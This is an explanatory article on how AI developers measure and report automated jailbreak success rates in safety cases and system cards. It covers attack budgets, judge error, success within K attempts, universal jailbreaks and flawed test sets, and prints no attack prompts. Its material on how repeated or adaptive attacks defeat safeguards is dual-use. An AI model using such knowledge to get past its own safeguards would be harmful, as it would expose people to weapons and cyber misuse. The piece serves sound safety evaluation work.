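# Reporting automated jailbreak success rates in AI developers' safety cases

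## What is a jailbreak success rate, and why does it appear in a safety case?

A jailbreak success rate measures how often attacks get past an AI model's safeguards. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets it to provide help its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. *Safeguards* are all the measures meant to prevent that help: training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring use, and banning accounts. Before a release, developers run programs that try many prompts against these safeguards, and they often publish the result in one sentence, such as "automated attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time".

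Some developers state the same thing the other way round. OpenAI reported in 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Either way the sentence is short, and someone who reads only "0.5% of the time" does not know:

- whether 0.5% is a share of the model's responses or of the harmful tasks in the test, two figures that can lie far apart;
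- how many tasks there were, and in which fields;
- how many tries the programs had at each task, and what they could spend;
- whether they replayed old attacks or worked out new ones against this model;
- which safeguards were running;
- who or what decided that an attack had succeeded, and how often that decision was wrong;
- what to compare 0.5% with.

### The parts of a test

Testers begin with a set of *requests*, each a harmful task that the attacker wants the model to carry out. The choice of requests can change the result a lot. For GPT-5.2, in December 2025, OpenAI adapted an academic test called StrongREJECT and removed the examples on which all its models, including the older GPT-4o, were already consistently safe. Nearly every model had been passing the full set, so the filtering made the test better at distinguishing between new models. It also means that the score can't be fairly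 compared with another company's score on the original test.

An attacking program then turns each request into a prompt that might get past the safeguards, and sends it to the model. An *attempt* is one response from the model to one request. The *attack budget* is the total the attacker may use, measured in attempts, calls to a helper model, money or time.

Attacks differ in what the attacker can see and in whether the attacker learns along the way. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker only sends inputs and reads outputs, as any chatbot customer can, and has no access to the model's weights, the numbers inside the model that are set by training. Most published rates come from attacks by prompting, according to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a critique of how researchers use these rates. Such rates provide little information about what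 someone could do with stolen or publicly released weights, because a person who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

In an *automated attack*, a program generates and sends the prompts, often with the help of another model. The attack is *static* if the tester fixes it in advance and *adaptive* if the attacker changes it based on the target's responses. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) describes a static test, in which the company checks whether an internal set of single-turn jailbreak templates makes the model answer requests it would otherwise have refused. Static tests are easy to repeat, and every model faces the same prompts. But a developer can, on purpose or not, train a model to withstand exactly those prompts. An adaptive attack more closely resembles the behaviour of a determined person, who keeps trying after the first refusal.

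A jailbreak success rate also depends on exactly which system was tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of a single model with different safeguards, so a rate for one can't be used to predict the rate for the other. xAI ran its templates against the underlying model. OpenAI describes layers of protection: refusals that the model learned in training, classifiers (small models that screen conversations for dangerous content), and detection after the fact. A test may cover one layer or all of them. Settings matter too, including the system prompt (the operator's standing instruction, placed before the user's text) and the amount of randomness in the model's answers.

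A developer can also lower the rate by making its filters block more. Anthropic did this openly with Claude Fable 5, setting a wider safety margin than for earlier models and accepting that the classifiers would block more harmless prompts. That may well be the right tradeoff for biological weapons, but the lower success rate is incomplete without the number of harmless requests refused.

Next, a *judge* decides whether each response counts as a success. The judge may be a person, but with thousands of responses it is usually a program, often another language model. Google (2025) calls its versions "autoraters" and uses them to speed up evaluation and labelling. A judge's *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless responses that it calls successes, and its *false-negative rate* is the share of real successes that it misses. When one version of GPT-5.2 scored worse than its predecessor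 on the jailbreak test, OpenAI investigated and attributed some of the failures to the judge.

Chouldechova and colleagues write P for the original request, L for the target system and J for the judge. Here, P′ is the prompt that the attack makes from P, and L(P′) is the target's response. The judge's score, J(L(P′); P), is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. With one attempt at each of n requests, the success rate is the sum of these scores divided by n. The judge scores the response against P rather than P′, so an attack fails if the target answers P′ but provides nothing useful for P.

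When testers make more than one attempt per request, an *attack success rate* can be the share of attempts or the share of requests that the judge counts as successful, and the two need separate names. *Success within K attempts* is the share of requests for which at least one of K attempts succeeds. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, runs the same benchmarks on each new release and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker reports the chance of a successful jailbreak within one attempt, so K is 1. In November 2026 its figures for jailbreaks seeking help with chemical weapons were 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A rate of 1.4% is hard to call high or low without a *baseline*, which is a result to compare it with. Here each model's rate serves as a baseline for the other's.

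### Why developers automate, and what people still find

The most obvious reason to automate jailbreak attempts is to save labour. Google DeepMind (2025) explained that it automated its attacks on Gemini because looking for vulnerabilities by hand is slow and inefficient, especially while the models keep changing. It was writing about prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads, but the same reasoning applies to jailbreaks. A program can also repeat a test exactly, which a tired person cannot.

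Repeating the same tests allows comparison between versions of a model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes regression testing, in which the company re-ran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to make sure that the new model withstood them. It then ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. Regression tests show whether old vulnerabilities remain fixed, but a model can pass them all and still be vulnerable to an attack that nobody had thought of when the list was drawn up.

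New ideas for jailbreaks still come largely from people. Gray Swan takes the attacks for its benchmarks from public jailbreaking competitions, so its automated figures measure resistance to attacks that people invented. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, includes a plan to make its internal red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report faults, combined. This suggests that the company's own testers were not already ahead. People are also better at noticing when an odd response that an automatic judge would pass over could lead to a jailbreak.

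### Finding a weakness and measuring a rate

Red-teamers traditionally wanted to know whether a system had a weakness and what it looked like. One successful attack is enough for that purpose. It shows that the safeguards can fail, whether it came after ten failed attempts or ten thousand.

Arguments over a single reported jailbreak are about whether it is real and whether it matters. In 2026 a researcher presented an apparent jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic reviewed the examples and said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. A success rate would not have settled either point. The useful measure for a single jailbreak is its severity. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body,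 has proposed grading each jailbreak by the capability an attacker gains, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. The scheme is modeled on CVSS, which security teams use to score software flaws.

Measuring a success rate is a different task, and Chouldechova and colleagues observe that red-teaming has increasingly moved towards it. They imagine a test in which one jailbreaking method succeeds 65% of the time and another 40%. Concluding that the first method is better means generalising to attacks nobody has run yet. As in a clinical trial, that requires a sample that represents some wider population and an outcome that reflects what one cares about. A trial that compared three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another would not be a fair test of the two treatments. Chouldechova and colleagues find that similar mismatches are common in published comparisons of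 success rates.

The same reasoning applies to a developer's 0.5%. The figure can accurately describe one test, but it predicts what will happen after release only to the extent that the developer's attacks resemble those of real attackers, who do not pick prompts at random. Suppose that one prompt template in 200 works, which is 0.5%, and that this template is a *universal jailbreak*, meaning a single jailbreak that works on most requests in a domain, above a threshold that the tester states. Once somebody posts it online, anyone who copies it succeeds on most requests, even though the other 199 templates fail. A red-teamer of the older kind would have put this finding on the first page, but an average can hide it.

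### What a safety case is

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry uses a definition from a British defence standard, which requires "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for a given application in a given operating environment. A safety case for a chatbot with filters therefore does not apply to the same model without them.

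Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people. They developed in response to disasters, notably the Windscale reactor fire in 1957, the Flixborough chemical works explosion in 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire in 1988. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) reports that engineers have relied on them for six decades, especially in the nuclear, defence and automotive sectors. The operator must explain step by step why the plant is safe, so that someone else can find any weak step. This outside check is more important for AI models because the developer usually writes the argument and also profits from the release.

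Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "safety case" as a formal term. The framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches one of these levels if it gives people with low to medium resources enough *uplift* towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack to add expected harm on a severe scale. Uplift is how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do without it. For a model that reaches such a level, the company requires a safety case, and an internal governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before the model is released to outside users. Anthropic's policy does not use "safety case" as a formal term, but its recommendations for the whole industry call for a similar "strong argument" that users will not become significantly more likely to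 cause catastrophic harm, which will probably need a strong case that the safeguards are hard to jailbreak.

If a model is too weak to help with a weapon, the developer can argue from that weakness and needs no jailbreak test. Once the model is capable enough to help, the developer has to argue that the safeguards keep attackers from getting that help and that the remaining risk is acceptable. A jailbreak success rate is evidence for the first claim. Google DeepMind's framework gives the example of a refusal rate and a jailbreak robustness that together imply that attackers are unlikely to get past the safeguards. It also lists other considerations, including how widely the company will deploy the model and what similar models from other companies already allow.

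The hard step is getting from a jailbreak success rate to the safety case's conclusion. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, describes the difficulty as choosing a metric for the safeguards and a threshold that is good enough for a given level of risk. Without these, a developer can't use a test result to decide whether to release a model. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues offer one approach, which is to estimate risk from the effort red-teamers need to get past the safeguards.

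### System cards, model reports and risk reports

Outsiders mostly find success rates in documents other than safety cases. A *system card* describes a model at its release, including what it can do, how the developer tested it, and what the tests found. OpenAI and Anthropic both used that name in September 2026, while xAI and Google DeepMind call their equivalents model cards. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* describes them as "simple, structured overviews", and the company was still updating them in November 2026. It puts the full results of its severe-risk evaluations in separate safety reports, such as the Frontier Safety Framework report for Gemini 3 Pro. Both system cards and model cards can contain a great deal of evidence without arguing for any conclusion about risk.

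"Model report" is the least settled of the names. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It has a section on "safety and security model reports", which a developer would write and keep up to date. Gray Swan uses "model report" for its own pages of test results, which the developers do not write. None of the four developers uses the term for the cards and reports described here.

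Anthropic publishes what it calls a *risk report* every three to six months, whether or not it has a new model out. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) goes further than the system cards. It covers safeguards and security controls as well as models, includes all the company's models, even those it runs only internally, and gives an overall judgement for each category of risk. That makes it the closest of these documents to a safety case, and outsiders can assess it as an argument. METR assessed the section on the risks of automated research in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

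The wider scope can reveal facts that no jailbreak test would catch. In the chemical and biological weapons section of a further risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its blocking classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025 until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to the disclosure. No one in those conversations would have needed a jailbreak to get past the classifiers, however low the success rate was for the public product.

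## What exactly does the percentage count?

A developer can run one test and truthfully report several success rates from it. Suppose a developer reports that "automated attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time" after testing 200 requests with 10 attempts at each, for a total of 2,000 attempts. The judge counted 10 responses as successes, and those came from 6 of the requests. The attacks therefore succeeded in 0.5% of attempts (10 out of 2,000) but on 3% of requests (6 out of 200).

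The same test yields more rates if we also assume that the requests cover five domains, with 40 in each, and that all six requests that got harmful help concern chemical weapons. We also assume that the ten attempts at each request used the same ten prompt templates, one per attempt, and that the best template worked on four requests.

| What the percentage counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
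| Attempts | 10 of 2,000 | 0.5% |
| Attempts, if the program leaves each request after its first success | 6 of 1,946 to 2,000 | 0.3% |
| Requests on which the best template worked | 4 of 200 | 2% |
| Requests on which any template worked | 6 of 200 | 3% |
| Chemical requests on which any template worked | 6 of 40 | 15% |

All the rates in the table are correct, even though the highest is fifty times the lowest. The 0.3% comes from a program that moves on to the next request as soon as it succeeds. It therefore makes fewer attempts at the requests where the model is weakest, and collects six successes instead of ten from almost as many attempts.

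If every request gets K attempts, the share of requests with at least one success is between one and K times the share of attempts that succeed. In the example, all ten successes could have come from one request (0.5% of requests) or from ten different ones (5%). Someone who knows only that 0.5% of attempts succeeded can't tell whether the model fails repeatedly on one request or occasionally on many.

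Similar success rates can come from very different numbers of scenarios. In July 2026 Anthropic published tests of Claude Opus 5 in which an attacking program had 200 attempts at each scenario. These were tests of prompt injection, not jailbreaks, but the arithmetic is the same. In coding tasks, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and the successes were spread across 13 of 40 scenarios. In tasks where the model operates a computer screen, 0.54% succeeded, but all the successes came from 1 of 14 scenarios, where about 15 of the 200 attempts succeeded.

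The two counts can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic turned on an extra safeguard for Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. Chance may explain both changes, but if Anthropic had published only one count instead of both, its choice would have determined whether the safeguard appeared to help.

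The denominator needs a definition too. In an earlier test of browser agents, Anthropic counted successes as a percentage of the attacks that each model "encountered", which excluded attacks on pages the model never opened. A jailbreak test raises the same problem when an input filter stops a prompt before the model sees it. If a filter had stopped 1,500 of the 2,000 attempts in the worked example and the developer had left those out, the ten successes would have been 2% of the remaining 500. That is the success rate against the model behind the filter, whereas counting the blocked attempts as failures would have given 0.5%, the rate against the whole product.

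Percentages in news reports often come without a unit. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier blocks one jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". If "cases" means attempts, a patient attacker may still get through, because the chance of at least one success grows with every attempt. The figure is much stronger if it counts requests that the classifier blocks however often the attacker tries.

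### What a rate estimates

Researchers usually report success within K attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, stress that this is "a fraction of goals, not of individual responses". Chouldechova and colleagues think the name "attack success rate" misleads people because it sounds like the fraction of attacks that succeed.

Their own framework starts from the idea that a published rate is an estimate of something else, in the way that a poll of 1,000 voters is an estimate of how a country will vote. To know what a jailbreak rate estimates, one has to specify:

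- the success criteria, written s, which define exactly what kind of response to a request counts as harmful help;
- the population of requests, written D, from which the test requests are supposed to be a sample;
- the conditions, written C, which cover what the attacker knows, what the attacker may spend and how the target is set up.

Together these define a probability, α. If someone attacks the system under C with a request drawn at random from D, α is the chance that the response meets s or, with K attempts, that at least one of the K responses does. Testers cannot observe α directly, so they use the judge as a stand-in for s, often an imperfect one, and the list of test requests as a stand-in for D.

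In the worked example, 0.5% is a good estimate of the chance that a random attempt succeeds, and 3% is a good estimate of the chance that at least one of ten attempts at a random request succeeds.

Chouldechova and colleagues then set two requirements for comparing rates. The first, *conceptual coherence*, requires that the probabilities behind the rates be the same kind of thing and that comparing them bear on the conclusion. The second, *measurement validity*, requires that each rate measure the probability it is supposed to measure. A precise definition isn't enough to make a measurement valid. They give the example of a tester who defines an undesirable response as any response containing the word "hibiscus". Anyone could apply that rule without error, but the resulting rate wouldn't measure anything about safety.

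Testing more requests reduces random error, but if the requests are harmless or the judge is biased, a test with 20,000 requests gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

Running the same test on an older and a newer model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, since the developer may have trained the newer model on the test prompts. Sometimes a fair comparison requires different tests. To compare how a system behaves in English and in French, for example, a tester needs a set of prompts in each language and the same definition of harm for both.

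### 89% against 31%

The clearest failure of coherence that Chouldechova and colleagues found is in a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who tested their own attack and an older one on Llama 2 13B Chat. The new attack scored 89% and the old one 31%, and Huang and colleagues concluded that theirs was more effective. The comparison matters here for its flawed method, since Llama 2 dates from 2023 and neither figure is evidence about current models.

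For the new attack, the testers collected 392 responses to each request. A scoring program picked the most promising one, and the request counted as a success if the judge accepted that response. For the old attack, they collected one response to each request. So 89% is an estimate of how often at least one of 392 responses is harmful, while 31% is an estimate of how often a single response is. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 responses.

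The new attack may still be better, but the published comparison can't show that. A resampling experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues suggests that repetition accounts for much of the gain. They also propose a fairer test. The older attack had generated 500 versions of its prompt for each request, but the testers used only the last. The fairer test would use 392 of those versions and count a request as a success if any of them worked.

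Two success rates measured differently can still show which model did better if the difference in method put that model at a disadvantage. In a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, Anthropic reported that an attacker had a 2.0% chance of successfully attacking Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts and a 3.1% chance of successfully attacking GPT-5.6 Sol with one. Fourteen more attempts could not have lowered the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Opus 5 did better on this test. Anthropic also ran its own models without additional safeguards and its competitors' models through their public endpoints, which may have had some. This too put Opus 5 at a disadvantage, so the ranking still holds. The claim that GPT-5.6 Sol is ten times as easy to attack as Opus 5 (20.0% against 2.0%, both within 15 attempts) is less secure, because nobody outside the other companies knows which safeguards those endpoints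 had.

Even the technical names for these rates are ambiguous. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one paper used "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one version of an attack succeeds, while another used it for the success rate of the single best version. These are the 3% and the 2% in the table above. In tests of two families of attack on three models, *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the share of requests on which any version worked was 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the share for the best version alone. The testers had already run all the versions, so they could have published both figures without further testing.

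### Are the requests really harmful?

Reporting a success rate assumes that a model does something wrong when it carries out the request, which isn't true for many test sets. In a large comparison of jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts meant to violate big AI companies' usage policies, ten for each of 16 categories. The models complied with between 31% and 52% of them on the first try without any jailbreak, so either the models were remarkably unsafe or the prompts were not very harmful.

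Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that some in the "adult content" category asked for tips on using dating apps or for an explanation of how subscription sites work. They also checked all ten prompts in the "political activities" category against the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time. Complying with one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Several asked whether the model *could* do something, such as help to build a lobbying tool, and a model could reply "yes, what do you need?" without building anything.

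Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented these rates as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban. But a model could comply with eight of these ten prompts while clearly breaking the policy only once, or not at all. In the example responses that Chu and colleagues published, Llama 3 refused the one prompt that clearly violated the policy.

Whether a request is harmful also depends on the developer's rules. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5 into four groups. Its classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits. They let through many low-risk dual uses and are not meant to block benign uses, such as taking malware apart to see how it works. Anthropic wants to block searches for software flaws that other widely available models can't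 find, and to permit other searches for flaws. If a tester included a permitted flaw-finding task in a set of "harmful" cyber requests, the model's answer would be counted as a successful attack even though the safeguards had worked as intended.

The percentage can also overstate the safeguards' strength if the test set is full of low-risk requests. The classifiers block a large fraction of these because of their wide safety margin, but refusing them hardly matters.

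### Building a better set of requests

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) is an example of more careful work. The team at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, built a set of 360 requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical and don't state any bad purpose, while the rest are less technical but openly harmful.

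Outside specialists reviewed the technical half. Two experts separately rated each request on whether it made scientific sense, whether it would do harm beyond ordinary dual use, and whether someone could reword it innocently and still get the same information. The last check removes a common kind of bad test item, such as a question about how to get a gun in order to shoot into a crowd. An attacker could get the same information by asking only how to get a gun.

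Some doubts remained after the review. The experts agreed less often about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap with industrial and educational ones. Experts did not review the openly harmful half, although language models and the team checked it. As a further check, the team sent the requests to the target models without a jailbreak, and the models refused almost all of the chemistry and explosives requests.

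Timm and colleagues also report each domain separately. Each of the five domains has 72 requests, so a jailbreak that worked on every chemical request and nothing else would score 100% for chemistry and 20% overall. Changes between model versions can also vary by domain. Of the jailbreaks an expert designed, 10 worked across the biological requests on xAI's Grok 4.3 and none did on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 was at least as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

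Comparing success rates across domains can be misleading. A model that fails on 10% of cyber requests and 2% of biological ones may have weaker cyber safeguards, or the cyber requests may have been easier to get answered. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's exam in one subject and a graduate exam in another. The comparison would make sense if both sets were samples of what real users ask, because the rates would then describe how often each kind of failure happens in practice.

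*Held-out* requests, which the attacker did not use when developing or choosing the attack, guard against mistaking a lucky result for an effective attack. Timm and colleagues tried 1,500 jailbreaks, enough that some would do well by luck. They screened each jailbreak on 8 requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least 4. They then tested these on 24 new requests, again keeping those that worked on at least half, and ran the remaining jailbreaks on all 72.

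The new requests help filter out jailbreaks that passed the first screen by chance. If each of the 1,500 jailbreaks actually worked on 20% of requests, independently for each request, about 84 would pass the first screen on a given model and domain. Each of those would have roughly a one in a thousand chance of also working on at least 12 of the 24 new requests, so probably none would pass both screens. A tester who stopped after the first screen would report about 84 jailbreaks with success rates of 50% or more.

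Some tests deliberately use no held-out requests. In the coding test of Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's attacking program had already practised on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models. Real attackers rarely get to practise on their exact target, and Anthropic called the test "deliberately permissive". For a safety case this errs on the side of caution, but the 0.56% shouldn't be compared with rates from tests that use unseen scenarios.

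### Which system did the tester attack?

The conditions of an attack include the target's settings, and a developer may test settings that no customer can use. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in Claude Cowork, a product in which the model can operate a web browser. Without safeguards, 3.70% of prompt injection attempts succeeded. With "auto mode", the strongest set of safeguards, none did. But Cowork never runs without safeguards. When auto mode is off, it still screens what the model reads for hidden instructions, and Anthropic did not test that configuration. Neither figure therefore applies to customers who leave auto mode off, though the rate for them presumably lies between the two.

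Testing the bare model shows how much the safeguards contribute and how bad things could get if they failed. But a safety case for the product needs a rate for each configuration that customers can choose.

Many models also let the customer choose how long the model reasons before it answers. Timm and colleagues ran most models at a high reasoning level because, they explain, more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. The effect may not be consistent. In Anthropic's prompt injection tests, switching on extended reasoning cut the share of attempts that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

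Timm and colleagues test models at their strongest setting and call this choice conservative. It is conservative for their purpose, which is to show that some models are easy to jailbreak. A developer who wants to show that a model is safe has to test the weakest setting on sale.

A jailbreak success rate also covers only the access tier that was tested. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use Fable, the configuration with strong cyber and biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A low success rate for Fable doesn't show that a malicious employee of an approved organisation couldn't misuse Mythos. The safety of Mythos depends partly on the vetting of applicants, which a jailbreak test doesn't measure.

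A product that customers think of as one model may also use two. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (DeepLearning.AI, June 2026) looked at how this affects tests of ability. When a task triggered Claude Fable 5's safeguards, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. On a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% on those that went to Opus 4.8. In a jailbreak test of such a product, some of the responses the judge scores will come from the weaker model, and a harmful answer from Opus 4.8 points to a different fault than one from Fable 5.

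The percentage also depends on how testers access the model. Timm and colleagues sent single messages, sometimes with scripted follow-ups, through companies' APIs, so their results do not cover a model working as an agent with tools.

### How universal is universal?

Some testers count jailbreaks instead of attempts or requests. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain (54 out of 72). Of 1,000 jailbreaks that a program assembled at random, 63 (6.3%) were universal on Grok 4.5 and 18 (1.8%) on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 that an experienced red-teamer designed, 385 (77%) were universal on Grok and 231 (46.2%) on Gemini. These percentages are shares of jailbreaks, so they can't be compared with a share of attempts.

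All these counts depend on the 75% threshold. A jailbreak that works on 54 chemical requests and nothing else adds one to the total, but one that works on 53 requests in each of the five domains adds nothing, even though it would be more useful to most attackers. Lowering the threshold to 50% would probably raise the counts and could not reduce them, without any change in the models.

Timm and colleagues have reasons for a high threshold. It prevents a few badly chosen requests from deciding the result. Half the requests in each domain are technical and half are openly harmful, so a jailbreak that worked on every openly harmful request but no technical ones would reach only 50% and fail. Anyone who needs help with a long project also needs a jailbreak that keeps working from one step to the next. But the number of steps it must cover depends on the project, so no single percentage is right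 for all projects.

Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks grades breadth in steps instead of using a cut-off. A technique that works on only one software vulnerability scores zero for breadth, and the score rises with the number of different tasks the technique unlocks. Developers reporting a success rate could do the equivalent by publishing how many requests each jailbreak worked on and letting readers apply their own threshold.

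The judge's mistakes also change how successful a jailbreak must be to count as universal. In the FAR.AI tests, the judge missed 23.6% of real successes, so a jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests in a domain would score about 76% on average, which is barely enough to count as universal.

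## How much does the attacker's budget change the result?

In the worked example, attacks succeeded on 3% of requests within ten attempts. The developer chose to stop at ten, but an attacker using a program can make a hundred more with little effort. To judge the risk, readers need to know how the success rate grows with the number of attempts.

### Success within K attempts

Suppose that every attempt at a request has the same chance of success, p, and therefore fails with a chance of 1 − p. If the attempts are also independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others, the chance that all K of them fail is (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

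success within K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K

When p is 0.5%, the attacker has a 4.9% chance of success within 10 attempts, 39% within 100 and 99% within 1,000.

Real attacks often break both assumptions. In an adaptive attack, p can rise from one attempt to the next, but it can also fall. OpenAI makes GPT-6 Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk, so a long run of suspicious prompts may make the next one less likely to work. Independence fails most clearly when an attacker repeatedly sends the same prompt to a model whose randomness is switched off. The responses will be much the same, so a hundred attempts are barely more likely to succeed than one.

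### Why the average is not enough

The formula uses the chance of success on a particular request, but a published per-attempt rate is an average over all the requests in the test. Suppose three models are each jailbroken on 0.5% of attempts overall, attempts are independent, and the chance of success for each request stays constant.

| Chance of success per attempt | Within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 100 | Within 1,000 |
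|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% on every request | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| 5% on a tenth of requests, zero on the rest | 0.5% | 4.0% | 9.9% | 10% |
| 50% on 1% of requests, zero on the rest | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

With a single attempt per request, a tester could not tell these models apart. With 100 attempts, attackers succeed on 39% of requests against one model and on 1% against another. The model with the 1% rate isn't obviously safer, though. An attacker whose request is in that 1% will need two attempts on average, but would need about 200 against the other model, whose risk is spread evenly across requests.

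For a given average success rate per attempt, the share of requests that succeed within K attempts is highest when every request has the same rate. If the rates vary, more attempts are wasted on requests that have already succeeded. Putting the average into the formula therefore gives an upper bound, as long as the two assumptions hold. For an average of 0.5% and 1,000 attempts, that bound is 99%, which is too high to be reassuring.

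A developer can check how uneven the risk is by counting successes for each request. In the worked example from the previous section, ten successes came from six of the 200 requests. If every request had the same 0.5% chance, ten successes would usually have come from nine or ten requests, so the risk was probably uneven.

### The same number of calls for every attack

The budget can also change which attack looks stronger. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for comparing black-box attacks fairly. Each attack gets up to a fixed number of target calls (attempts) per request and stops at its first success. The result is a curve of success within one call, two calls and so on up to the limit. The paper also reports the average number of target calls used and counts calls to the attacker's helper model separately.

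Every response from the target counts as a call, including refusals, blocked responses and responses to practice attempts made before the main attack. Leaving out the practice calls could make an attack look more efficient than it is.

He and colleagues used the protocol to re-test 11 published attacks on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public test set. Against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024, an attack that uses a helper model to search for prompts succeeded on 60.5% of requests within 5 calls, while an attack that only samples random variations succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, random sampling had overtaken the helper-model search, with 96.0% against 91.5%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal between two other attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, where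 the one that started behind was ahead by the fifteenth attempt.

Which attack did better also depended on the target model. Within 100 calls, the helper-model search beat random sampling by 85.0% to 54.5% on GPT-4o but lost by 22.5% to 71.0% on one of OpenAI's open-weight models. These models are old, so the rates don't show how well current safeguards work. But a developer who tests a new model with one attack at one budget can't tell whether a different attack would have done far better.

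Some attacks gain nothing from a larger budget. One of the 11 attacks had only eight fixed prompts, so its success rate stopped rising after eight calls. It still succeeded on 90.7% of requests on average across five targets, more than all but one of the helper-model attacks reached in 100 calls. The call count doesn't include the work of writing those eight prompts.

### What stopping early does to the figures

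Stopping at the first success saves calls and doesn't affect success within K attempts, but it makes the average number of calls harder to interpret. In the test where the helper-model search succeeded on only 22.5% of requests, it used 85.7 calls per request on average, while successful requests averaged about 36 (own calculation). The overall average is higher because each failed request counts as 100 calls, the maximum, so failures contribute 77.5 of the 85.7 and successes only 8.2. Had the limit been 1,000, the overall average would probably have been several times higher with the same attack and target.

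A test that stops at the first success can't show whether the jailbreak would work again, which matters to an attacker with a long project. The judge's false positives also build up over attempts, so a test with a large budget needs a more accurate judge.

### Calls, computation, money and hours

He and colleagues chose target calls as their main unit because every black-box attack needs them and anyone can count them. Calls are also scarce for a real attacker, since companies watch for abuse and limit how fast a customer can send prompts. But a one-line prompt and a 100-page prompt both count as one call, and the count doesn't reflect prices. The protocol also doesn't yet cover attacks that take several turns of conversation.

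Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count computing operations instead. Processing text with a language model takes roughly 2 × N × L operations, where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and L is the number of tokens (the word fragments the model reads and writes). They add up the operations for the target, the helper model and the judge, and plot the share of requests that have succeeded against that total.

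Measuring the computation an attack needs can reveal differences that its success rate doesn't show. Against one model that had not yet had any safety training, three attacks all succeeded on 100% of requests within ten attempts. To succeed on half of the requests, they needed between 9.2 trillion and 59.3 trillion operations per request on average. The computation needed can also vary by subject. For a model with extra safety training, succeeding on half of the requests took about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime.

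Counting operations also has problems. Outsiders don't know the size of most commercial models, so they can only guess N. The count also may not reflect what the attacker spends, because the target runs on the developer's computers and the attacker pays the advertised price whatever the computation costs. A larger model can also look more secure just because it is larger. In tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, the most compute-intensive attack needed 20 times as many operations to reach the halfway point against a target with 7 billion parameters as against one with 0.5 billion. The larger model takes about 15 times as many operations to process each token, so much of that increase would have appeared even if the two models had been equally easy to jailbreak.

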